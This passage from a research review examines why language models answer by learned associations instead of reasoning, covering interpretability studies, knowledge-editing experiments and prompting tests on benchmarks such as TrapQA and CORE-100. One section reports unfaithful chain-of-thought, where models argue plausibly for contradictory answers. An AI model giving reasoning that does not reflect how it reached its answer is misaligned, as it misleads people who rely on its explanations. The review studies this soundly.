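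The first is the model's preference for the wrong answer, and the second is the ideal predictor's preference for the right one. If both are positive, then

ℓ ≥ (g + d) / 2.

This theorem measures how far the model is from the ideal. It holds for any wrong preference, including one that comes from missing knowledge, so it adds no evidence that frequency causes the preference.

### An example with numbers

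Suppose the shortcut path was 50 times as frequent in training as the intended path, and the evidence in the prompt favors the intended path by 10:1. The evidence reduces the odds in favor of the shortcut from 50:1 to 5:1, so the model is still more likely to give the wrong answer.

If each path always produces its own answer, the wrong answer has a probability of 5/6, or about 0.833, and the right answer has a probability of 1/6, or about 0.167. The model's preference for the wrong answer is g = 0.667. If the ideal predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05, then d = 0.90. The loss is at least

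(0.667 + 0.90) / 2 ≈ 0.783.

With only two possible answers, this is also the exact loss. Evidence of 100 to 1 would have left odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the right answer, so the model would have preferred it.

### Does the theorem assume its conclusion?

The first theorem does not allow the calculation in this example, because it assumes that the prompt leaves the relative odds at 50 to 1. This nearly assumes the result, since the more frequent path must win if nothing in the prompt can favor one path over the other. The assumption also ignores that a word such as "not" should count against the shortcut, which is what makes these questions interesting.

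Hu and colleagues argue that the assumption describes certain cases. If two keys rarely occurred together in training, the model may not have learned which one matters when both are present, so it falls back on their separate frequencies. It may have learned to choose between keys that often occurred together. Researchers with access to the training data could test this by checking whether models do better on those pairs.

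They also give a weaker version of the theorem, in which the prompt does count as evidence but only up to a limit. The prompt multiplies the prior of each path by a weight between 1/B and B. At worst for the shortcut, its weight is 1/B and the intended path's weight is B, so

odds of the shortcut after the prompt ≥ (odds before the prompt) / B².

Evidence of 10 to 1 corresponds to B² = 10, or B ≈ 3.2, and gives the 5 to 1 result in the example. This version also allows several paths on each side, whose priors are summed.

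The weaker version answers the objection that the prompt has no effect. However, no one has measured B for a language model, so the theorem shows only that a strong enough prior will outweigh weak enough evidence, which is true of any reasoner that combines the two. If a question states that the person did not formulate special relativity, that should reduce the odds of Einstein to zero, however often his name appeared in training. The frequencies alone do not explain why the model treats a decisive condition as limited evidence.

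### Predictions and real frequencies

Hu and colleagues did not test their model against real frequencies, and their fame scores cannot replace counts of specific associations. Zhang and colleagues tested their formula only on data whose frequencies they had set themselves, and they say that precisely measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge is an open problem.

The correlation that Sun and colleagues found in Dolma comes closest to testing Hu and colleagues' model of keys and tasks, which compares how often a trigger occurs with the wrong answer and with the right one. If the wrong answer occurs in 20% of the trigger's documents, the model predicts an error when the right answer occurs in 2% of them, but not when it occurs in 60%. Sun and colleagues counted only how often the trigger occurs with the wrong answer, and they started from cases in which the language model had already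 failed.

Researchers could make the full comparison by testing OLMo on TrapQA's questions and probes and counting both associations in Dolma. The counting would need care, because a document stating that Edward Witten never won the Nobel Prize mentions both the person and the prize, just as a document about a winner would.

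## Evidence from inside the model

Counts of training documents show only which associations a model could have learned. Researchers can also examine what a model computes between reading a question and answering it, which can show whether it works out the bridge entity. The answer alone can't show this, because a model can reach the same answer to the Johansson question directly or through 1984.

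### Activations, features and interventions

A language model processes a prompt in layers, often about 32 in a small model. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. One part of the layer, attention, copies information between tokens, and the rest processes each token separately. The numbers a model computes for a particular prompt are called its activations, and unlike its weights, they change from prompt to prompt.

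A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the same number may rise for several unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas. One tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state x from a small number of patterns:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

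Each d is the fixed pattern of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For any one token, nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading passages where it is active, so a label such as "Texas" is their interpretation.

An intervention changes activations while the model is running. If weakening a Texas feature makes "Austin" less likely, the answer depended on it.

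### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin" without writing out any reasoning. It could have identified Texas first or memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

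Researchers approximated Haiku's calculations with a replacement model made of 30 million features, then drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another. The Dallas features activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features raised the probability of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin", bypassing the Texas features.

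The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place. They had found these features with similar prompts; the California features, for example, came from a prompt about Oakland. The table gives the results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Without intervention, "Austin" had a probability of 98%.

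| Features activated in place of Texas | Most likely answer | Probability, % |
|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97 |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78 |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92 |
| China | Beijing | 66 |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93 |

The prompt still contained "Dallas" in every case. A model that had memorized the sentence would have kept answering "Austin", so this is good evidence that Haiku's answer depends on the step through Texas. The last three places are not U.S. states, and their features had to be four times as strong as those for California and Georgia to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a calculation about states.

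The experiment doesn't show how much the direct link contributes. The researchers set the Texas features to minus twice their usual value, which may suppress "Austin" more than removing them would. Setting them to zero would better test whether the direct link alone can produce the answer.

Haiku therefore seems to have reasoned and used a shortcut at the same time, so it may be wrong to treat the two as alternatives. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes for almost every prompt they studied. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one route led from his name to basketball, and another from the word "sport" to sports in general.

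Both routes in the Dallas example lead to the same answer, so the direct link does no harm. In the question about Emma Stone and the Olympics, the routes would lead to different answers, and a model could work out the year correctly but still answer wrongly because the association was stronger. Tracing such questions would show more about shortcut errors than tracing questions where both routes lead to the same answer.

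The Dallas example shows that both routes can exist in one model, but not how common this is. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The replacement model reproduces Haiku's calculations imperfectly, and the graphs do not explain why attention copies information from one token rather than another. The Dallas prompt needs only a one-word fact, unlike the car wash question, which depends on an unstated condition. The log-probability sweeps for that question measured how the answer changed with distance, but did not trace the model's steps in reaching it.

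*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reuses the Dallas and Oakland prompts to test which features carry over from one city to the other. It reports that 64% of early-layer features did, while features that promote a particular answer, such as "Austin", appeared in later layers and were more specialized. This is consistent with models applying a general procedure to different cities. But the two prompts differ in only one word, so features that respond to the shared words should carry over even without such a procedure. The study also covers only four small families of prompts.

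### Two-step questions without a known shortcut

Other researchers have used many more questions to estimate how often models take the intermediate step. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether describing him, rather than someone else, made the model recall him internally, and whether stronger recall improved its use of stored information about him.

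For some relation types, they found evidence of both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, however, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

A model might still answer such a prompt by associating the song directly with the singer's mother. The later study by Yang and colleagues, which introduced the SOCRATES benchmark, excluded questions whose first and last entities appeared in the same document. It also excluded questions that a simpler fact would answer. The Johansson question fails this rule because the United States, which hosted the 1984 Games, is also her country of birth.

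Another filter removes lucky guesses. The researchers replaced the name in the question with "the person", or removed the whole description of the year. If a model still answered correctly, they did not count its correct answer to the full question. This rule may be too strict, because a model that can guess an answer may also have worked it out. The researchers also excluded responses that wrote out the bridge entity or listed several candidates.

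The table gives the results for the two models that most often combined facts successfully. Both are now several generations old. The percentages cover only questions where the model knew both facts.

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, % | GPT-4o, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4 | 7.6 |

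The overall scores are low mainly because the bridge entity is a year in 96% of the questions. The high scores for countries come from at most 166 questions, and 138 of these start from a university. A typical one asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is located.

The two groups also differ in their second step. A question that goes through a country usually asks for an anthem or a country code, while one that goes through a year often asks for a Nobel laureate or an Olympic host. Models may be worse at using years as a bridge, or they may have learned the facts needed for the second step less well. Yang and colleagues suggest that models more often learn facts about countries together during training.

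GPT-4o combined the facts 92.8% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning, so most of its failures without written reasoning were not due to missing facts or an inability to combine them.

Yang and colleagues looked for the bridge entity inside a smaller model, Mistral 7B, using Patchscopes. They took the hidden state at the end of a description such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" and inserted it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what was inserted. If the model then produces "1984", the hidden state contained the year. The bridge entity appeared more often when it was a country than when it was a year. This suggests that models often fail on years because they don't work out the year, although Patchscopes may also be worse at detecting years than countries.

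Because OLMo-7B's training data is public, Yang and colleagues could run a stricter check, confirming that the first and last entities had never appeared in the same training sequence. OLMo learned both facts for 110 questions during training, and it answered 13 of those questions correctly at some point. For 12 of the 13, it learned to answer the two single-fact questions before the combined one. So even a small model can combine facts without this kind of shortcut, but it seldom does.

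### A second step that starts too late

A model can work out the bridge entity and still answer incorrectly. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose answer is Yoko Ono and whose bridge entity is John Lennon. They compared correct answers with errors in six open models, using questions where the model knew both facts.

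Depending on the model, Patchscopes detected the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of cases with correct answers and 41% to 78% of cases with wrong answers. These models therefore often took the first step even when their final answer was wrong. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9.

This order may explain the errors. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact that an early layer can retrieve may not be available in a later one. If a model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may be unable to retrieve his spouse's name. In a paired test like TrapQA, this would look like an error on known facts, even though no competing association caused it.

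To test the idea, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer and let the model continue, so that the early layers could process it. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the models had got wrong, depending on the model and on which token's hidden state was moved.

These percentages are upper limits on what the method could achieve in practice, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Some successes could be luck, especially on questions with few plausible answers. The same rule also makes it unsurprising that back-patching preserved every answer that was already correct. Comparing back-patching with an equal number of random changes to the hidden states would show how much luck contributes.

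The evidence on timing is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model answered incorrectly and at layer 8.9 when it answered correctly, as the explanation predicts. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. A late first step may therefore cause some failures without being the main cause in every model.

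Biran and colleagues also tried to exclude shortcuts, by removing questions that a model could answer from a shortened prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is". This safeguard is weaker than the one in SOCRATES. Many documents presumably mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model might use that association even if it needs the full prompt to produce the answer.

### Old answers in edited models

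Researchers can also change the bridge entity by editing a model's weights. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned that Japan will host the next Olympic Games and is then edited to replace Japan with France. When asked which continent will host the Games, the edited model should answer Europe. If it still answers Asia, it may have stored a direct association between the Games and Asia.

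Ju and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with three methods, MEND, ROME and MEMIT. They used 3,000 chains of two to four facts and asked three versions of each multi-hop question. They attributed a failure to a shortcut if the model answered every single-fact question correctly after the edit but still gave the old answer to the multi-hop question. Depending on the model and method, this happened for at least one version in 14.6% to 24.1% of cases, and for all three in 9.2% to 11.9%. In the abstract, they attribute about 20% of failures to shortcuts, but the percentages above are shares of all edited cases.

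A model can give the old answer after an edit without having skipped a step. The edit may change the answer to "Which country will host the next Olympic Games?" but leave the old fact available elsewhere in the model. The model could then go from Japan to Asia, following the intended path with an outdated fact. Applying Patchscopes to the edited models could show whether they skipped the step, because the old country should appear in the hidden state only if the model had taken the intermediate step.

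Ju and colleagues also compared the neurons that contribute to single-fact and multi-hop answers. They raised each neuron from zero to its usual value in 20 steps and estimated how much this increased the probability of the answer. If N₁ is the set of important neurons for the single-fact questions and N₂ is the set for the multi-hop question, the overlap is

O = |N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁|.

The researchers expected a shortcut to lower the overlap. In GPT-J, the overlap was 3.41% for questions whose first and last entities appeared together at most ten times in Wikipedia, and 2.89% for the others. With written reasoning, it was 3.61% and 3.46%, respectively. The differences are in the expected direction but very small. Since the overlap is so low throughout, it may be a poor measure of whether the model follows the same steps.

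They then set the important neurons for the multi-hop questions to zero, using questions whose first and last entities appeared together more than ten times. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the old answer, or the right new one, to at least one of the three versions.

| Model and editing method | Old answer, before | After | Right answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
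| GPT-J, MEND | 25.83 | 25.35 | 29.15 | 29.62 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 18.80 | 17.52 | 13.67 | 15.77 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 25.92 | 22.13 | 12.53 | 14.05 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEND | 31.06 | 21.47 | 24.97 | 23.75 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, ROME | 32.10 | 25.36 | 17.66 | 19.18 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, MEMIT | 29.34 | 22.12 | 17.46 | 20.13 |

Removing these neurons made old answers less common in every case, but right answers increased by less than three points. In LLaMA-2 7B with MEND, old answers fell the most, and right answers also became slightly less common. The removal therefore did not usually make the model follow the intended path.

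It is also unclear whether the neurons stored a shortcut. Some may just promote the old answer, as the "say Austin" features do in Haiku. Removing a neuron that promotes the word "Asia" would make that answer less likely whether the model had reached it directly or through Japan.

### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Studies of features offer a possible reason why a model invents a biography instead of declining to answer. The model may have a signal for whether it recognizes a name, and that signal may influence whether it answers.

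Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such signals in the small open model Gemma 2 2B and its larger version, Gemma 2 9B. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they calculated

s = f(known) − f(unknown),

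where f is the share of entities in each group that activate the feature. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. The best features worked for all four types of entity and were in the middle layers. The leading unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", which are altered versions of familiar names.

Ferrando and colleagues then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening one feature at a time. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time, and could also make it refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce this feature, it refused much less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. The evidence that unfamiliarity causes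 refusals in this model is therefore stronger than the evidence that familiarity suppresses them.

The unknown-entity feature also weakened the attention that normally carries facts about the entity to the end of the prompt, so it affects retrieval as well as the decision to refuse. The effects on refusal were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern added in the interventions was also about twice as large as the hidden state, so the results may exaggerate the feature's role in ordinary use.

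Lindsey and colleagues found clearer evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku that familiarity suppresses refusals. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku said it could find no record of him. Features associated with being unable to answer appear to be active by default when a user asks Haiku a question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the default features. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

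This system can fail when Haiku recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for known entities and answers were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined without any intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's coauthors.

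Two associations may have combined to produce the Karpathy error. His name was familiar, which made Haiku more likely to answer, and his link with deep learning then made a famous paper in that field a plausible guess. Familiarity is usually a reasonable sign that a model has some information about a person, but the model may still lack the particular fact in question.

One invented paper can't show how often this happens. Suppressing the same features in the question about Jordan also sometimes made Haiku express uncertainty, even though it knew the answer, so a refusal after strong suppression doesn't prove that these features caused the original error. Activating the unknown-name features didn't make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, whereas Ferrando and colleagues did get Gemma to refuse. Lindsey and colleagues say that their account probably captures only part of the mechanism.

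Recognizing a name also can't explain most errors on TrapQA's scientist questions, where the model has no option to decline and needs the fact that distinguishes the two people.

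## Experiments that try to remove the shortcut

Most users can't change features inside a model as researchers do, but they can let it reason for longer, reword the prompt, supply facts or hide the names. Developers can also train the model further. Most experiments with these methods measure accuracy, which can rise even if the model relies on associations as much as before.

Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong when an association points to the right answer and 30% when it points to a wrong one. If a new prompt lowers these rates to 5% and 25%, the model makes fewer mistakes, but its error rate is still 20 points higher when the association is misleading. If the prompt lowers only the second rate, to 15%, it has weakened the shortcut. An experiment therefore needs a measure besides overall accuracy, such as the difference between paired questions or the error rate on facts the model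 knows.

### More reasoning on TrapQA

Hu and colleagues provide such a measure because they asked separately for the decisive facts about each pair of scientists. The table compares error rates, in percent, with less and more reasoning, which for DeepSeek V3.2 meant its chat and reasoner modes.

| Model | All questions, less reasoning | All questions, more | Both probes right, less reasoning | Both probes right, more |
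|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90 | 6.22 | 18.99 | 2.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23 | 10.56 | 34.46 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76 | 10.26 | 7.91 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.50 | 3.15 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

With more reasoning, Claude's errors on questions where it got both probes right fell from 424 to 66, and its other errors fell from 275 to 116. For DeepSeek, the same two counts fell from 600 to 140 and from 489 to 169. In both models, the first group of errors, which a shortcut might explain, fell by a larger proportion than the second.

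With reasoning, Claude also answered both probes correctly on 86.26% of questions, up from 76.34%. But this would have lowered its overall error rate only to about 21.8% if its error rates had stayed the same on questions where it knew both facts and on questions where it didn't. Most of the drop in errors therefore came from using the facts better.

This is good evidence that reasoning can prevent errors on known facts. It doesn't show that associations caused those errors, because reasoning also makes a model less likely to overlook the word "never" or confuse the candidates.

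The other two models' error counts changed little. GPT-5.2 made 44 fewer errors and Gemini made 19 more, which may be chance. Each company defines its own "low" and "high" settings, so GPT-5.2 may already have reasoned a good deal at "low".

### Higher accuracy with the same gap

MemoReason measures how much familiar names help by comparing real texts with invented ones. Tighidet and colleagues compared OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which answers directly, with OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning first. On reasoning questions, the Think model scored 15.00 points higher than the Instruct model on real texts and 12.62 points higher on invented ones, so its gap between real and invented texts was 2.38 points larger. The two models also differ in their training, so written reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

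GPT-OSS-20B allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run at three levels of effort. The table gives its accuracy on all questions.

| Reasoning effort | Real texts, % | Invented texts, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium removed about 38% of the errors on real texts but only about 18% of those on invented texts. The changes in the gap between the two were not statistically significant, so extra reasoning may not have widened it, but there is no sign that the gap narrowed. High effort gave lower accuracy than medium effort on both kinds of text.

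Direct copying may have become rarer. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave the original answer in 2.5% of its published failures on reasoning questions, and OLMo-3-7B-Think did so in 1.0%. These rates are probably too low, as explained earlier, but copying caused few of the failures in either model.

The worked examples in EUREQA had a similar effect. They showed models how to start from the named entity in the last layer and work back to the answer. On hard five-layer questions, they raised ChatGPT's score by 31.8 points, GPT-4's by 15.0 and Gemini-Pro's by 4.3, but on two-layer questions Gemini-Pro scored 6 points lower with them.

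But the examples hardly changed how much accuracy the models lost between one layer and five. ChatGPT lost 15.1 points without them and 14.3 with them, GPT-4 lost 13.4 and 14.1, and Gemini-Pro lost 27.8 both times. So the models improved about as much on questions that kept the informative names as on those that replaced them with descriptions. If the examples had encouraged models to reason instead of guessing from semantic cues, as Li and colleagues suggest, the loss should have shrunk.

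The comparison has two weaknesses. Models usually wrote out some reasoning even without examples, so the comparison is not between reasoning and no reasoning. The examples may also have raised scores by encouraging models to list candidates, which the lenient scoring rule rewards.

Li and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores several next steps before choosing one. They had ChatGPT split each question into layers and solve them in order, but it never produced a valid final answer. This failure may have a simpler cause than shortcuts, such as ChatGPT not following the format. Li and colleagues also predict that no other prompting method will do much better than ordinary written reasoning unless it forces the model to follow the correct chain, but one method tested on one model is little evidence for such a broad prediction.

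### Putting the name back

ShadowBench questions leave out a person's name. Maharjan and Liu found that models wrote this name in their reasoning and then answered as if the question had contained it. This follows the intended path, but the models still depend on the name to retrieve the second fact.

Maharjan and Liu compared answers with and without reasoning in only two small models. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B gained 4 to 8 points in all six groups of people. Llama-3-8B gained about 7 to 19 points on famous people but lost about 3 to 7 points on obscure ones. It may have named the wrong person and then tried to match an option to that person, although they do not report how often this happened. Some of its scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

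GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always wrote out their reasoning, so GPT-5.4 had a chance to work out the name and still lost 20.63 points on obscure actors.

### Why reasoning helps a model remember

It is less clear why reasoning should help a model remember one fact than why it helps with a five-step question. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with reasoning on or off. They tested the models on 2,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions datasets, most of which needed only one fact.

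Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model gives n answers and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, a model that is right in two of 100 answers has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@50 of about 75%. A high value at large k therefore shows that the model can produce the fact, even if it rarely does.

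Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labeled as needing several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones. Fewer than 100 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified were multi-step, so this comparison is imprecise.

Gekhman and colleagues then looked for the cause in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the length of the original. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the sentence only once helped less. The model seems to use the extra tokens for computation that does not depend on their content. More filler helped on SimpleQA-Verified up to about 2,000 tokens, after which the benefit shrank.

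With its normal reasoning, the model's expected accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9%. If these figures are comparable with those for meaningless filler text, the filler provided most of the benefit on a single attempt. Real reasoning had a clearer advantage when the model made many attempts.

The content of the reasoning also mattered. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without reasoning but got the answer right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted such facts from its reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in a new prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than filler of the same length. They call the effect factual priming.

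Factual priming works through association, because recalling the first nine kings makes the name of the tenth more likely. Reasoning can therefore bring up words whose associations favor the right answer, as well as replace association with logic.

A model can also recall false statements. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check each recalled statement. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the answers were correct when all the recalled statements were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

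Harder questions could explain some of this difference, since they may lead to both false facts and wrong answers. So the researchers compared success rates on the same question with and without false facts in the reasoning. They plotted one rate against the other and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where they expected 1 if false facts had no effect. But each rate could come from as few as ten answers, and random error in the rate on the horizontal axis lowers the slope even when there is no effect. The average difference between the two rates would be a better test.

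They also simulated keeping only reasoning in which every recalled fact was true. Expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on one dataset and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other. However, the program that checked the facts had web search, and a system with web search could often look up the answer directly.

### Reasoning that defends a fixed answer

Written reasoning can also hide a shortcut. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" In some cases, models consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time, so a reader who saw only one argument might notice nothing wrong.

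This happened at rates of up to 13% in production models, but it was rare in models trained to reason before answering, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues give preliminary evidence that the cause is a preference for the word "yes" or "no". Such a preference differs from an association between two entities, so the rates don't measure how often reasoning hides the shortcuts in TrapQA or EUREQA.

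A common test for such after-the-fact reasoning is whether a model gives the same answer without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers with and without reasoning matched mostly on questions where the model already held a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak. Matching answers are therefore poor evidence that the written reasoning is misleading, since a model that knows the answer well will also give it both times. The result also raises the possibility that reasoning changes answers least when an association is strongest, although the study did not test this with entity associations.

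### A prompt that names the task first

Jo tried to correct Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the car wash question with a short prompt that told the model to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. This is the STAR method, which people use to prepare for job interviews. Jo tested the prompt alone and with other material, asking the question 20 times under each condition.

| Added to the question | Recommended driving, % |
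|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user | 30 |
| Role and STAR | 85 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 95 |
| All of these and further retrieved context | 100 |

Jo thinks the task step made the difference. With the role and STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model had written that the car needed to move, driving was the natural way to continue.

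The same structure could make mistakes harder to correct. When the model answered wrongly without STAR, it nearly always changed its answer after Jo asked how the car would get washed. With the role and STAR, it did so in two of three cases, but three cases are too few to draw a conclusion from.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) then tested whether STAR would work inside the prompt of InterviewMate, Jo's interview-coaching product, which is more than 60 lines long. With the short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and in all 100 attempts of a repeat test. With the same instructions inside the InterviewMate prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

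Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may have made the model give its answer before reasoning. One response began with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. With the second profile, the model mentioned the constraint in seven responses but recommended driving in only two of them. It also recommended driving in four responses where Jo's program found no mention of the constraint.

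The order of answer and reasoning is a plausible cause, but the three conditions do not isolate it, because the longer prompt also has the model play a job candidate and adds rules about length and style. A better test would remove only the instructions that put the answer first. None of the conditions gives the model the question on its own, so they can't show how much of Sonnet 4.6's perfect score came from STAR and how much from the newer model.

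Neither study tests a version where the user can walk, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. A prompt that draws attention to the car might lead models to recommend driving in that case too.

### Prompts tested on pairs

CORE-100 includes both versions of each scenario, so it can detect this problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested three general prompts on four models, for a total of 12 preregistered comparisons. They told the model to think step by step in the first prompt, to list the conditions necessary for the goal in the second, and to break the goal into steps or resources in the third.

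They also tried a fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. They analyzed it separately because it hints at the difference that the benchmark measures. The table gives the change in selectivity.

| Model | Step by step | List conditions | Break down goal | Imagine resource absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
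| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

Only one of the 12 registered comparisons showed a significant change after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A prompt to break down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, from an already high 0.843. The estimated effect of the same prompt was negative for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4. The prompt "Think step by step" made almost no difference, perhaps because models such as DeepSeek R1 already reason before answering.

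The prompt about an absent resource shows how a score based only on questions with a constraint can mislead. The prompt made DeepSeek R1 more cautious and much less selective: it chose the demanding action almost as often as before when the constraint applied, but 31 percentage points more often when the constraint did not apply.

Overall results were better on HOB, the earlier benchmark, where listing the necessary conditions raised GPT-5.4's score from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. These scores cover all 500 prompts and use the strict rule that all ten answers must be right. Llama 4 Scout's whole gain came from prompts without a constraint, where accuracy rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On prompts with a constraint, where the method was meant to help, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

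Some of these changes may also come from the grading. HOB gives its judge the constraint even when the judge is grading the version without it. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this with GPT-5.4 as judge, using CORE-100 answers whose correct grades they knew. When the grading instructions included the constraint, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without a constraint as wrong. When the instructions omitted the constraint, its grades matched the known ones in all 480 cases. HOB uses a different judge, which agreed with people much more often than such an error rate would allow.

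Hu and colleagues suggest several remedies but do not test them. One is to have a model identify the decisive condition before it answers. This resembles the prompt that lists necessary conditions, which did not reliably help any of the four models on CORE-100. That prompt might work better on TrapQA's scientist questions, which state the decisive condition openly. Another remedy is to ask for the facts separately and reconsider any answer that conflicts with them.

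### When supplying facts helps

Putting the facts in the prompt almost eliminated errors on TrapQA's scientist questions. When Hu and colleagues supplied full profiles of both scientists, DeepSeek without reasoning made 99 errors on 2,925 questions (3.38%), Claude with less reasoning made five, and the other six settings made none. The models can therefore compare two scientists when given the facts.

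Supplying facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy on EUREQA. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of candidates from DBpedia for 300 hard five-layer questions. If a question mentioned that the film *Storm Warning* starred Actor D, for example, the prompt listed Ginger Rogers, Steve Cochran, Ronald Reagan and Doris Day. Each list had at most 20 names and always included the right one. GPT-4 scored 62.0%, compared with 61.9% in the main test. The margin of error for 300 questions is about 5.5 points either way, so the lists might have had a small effect but probably not a large one.

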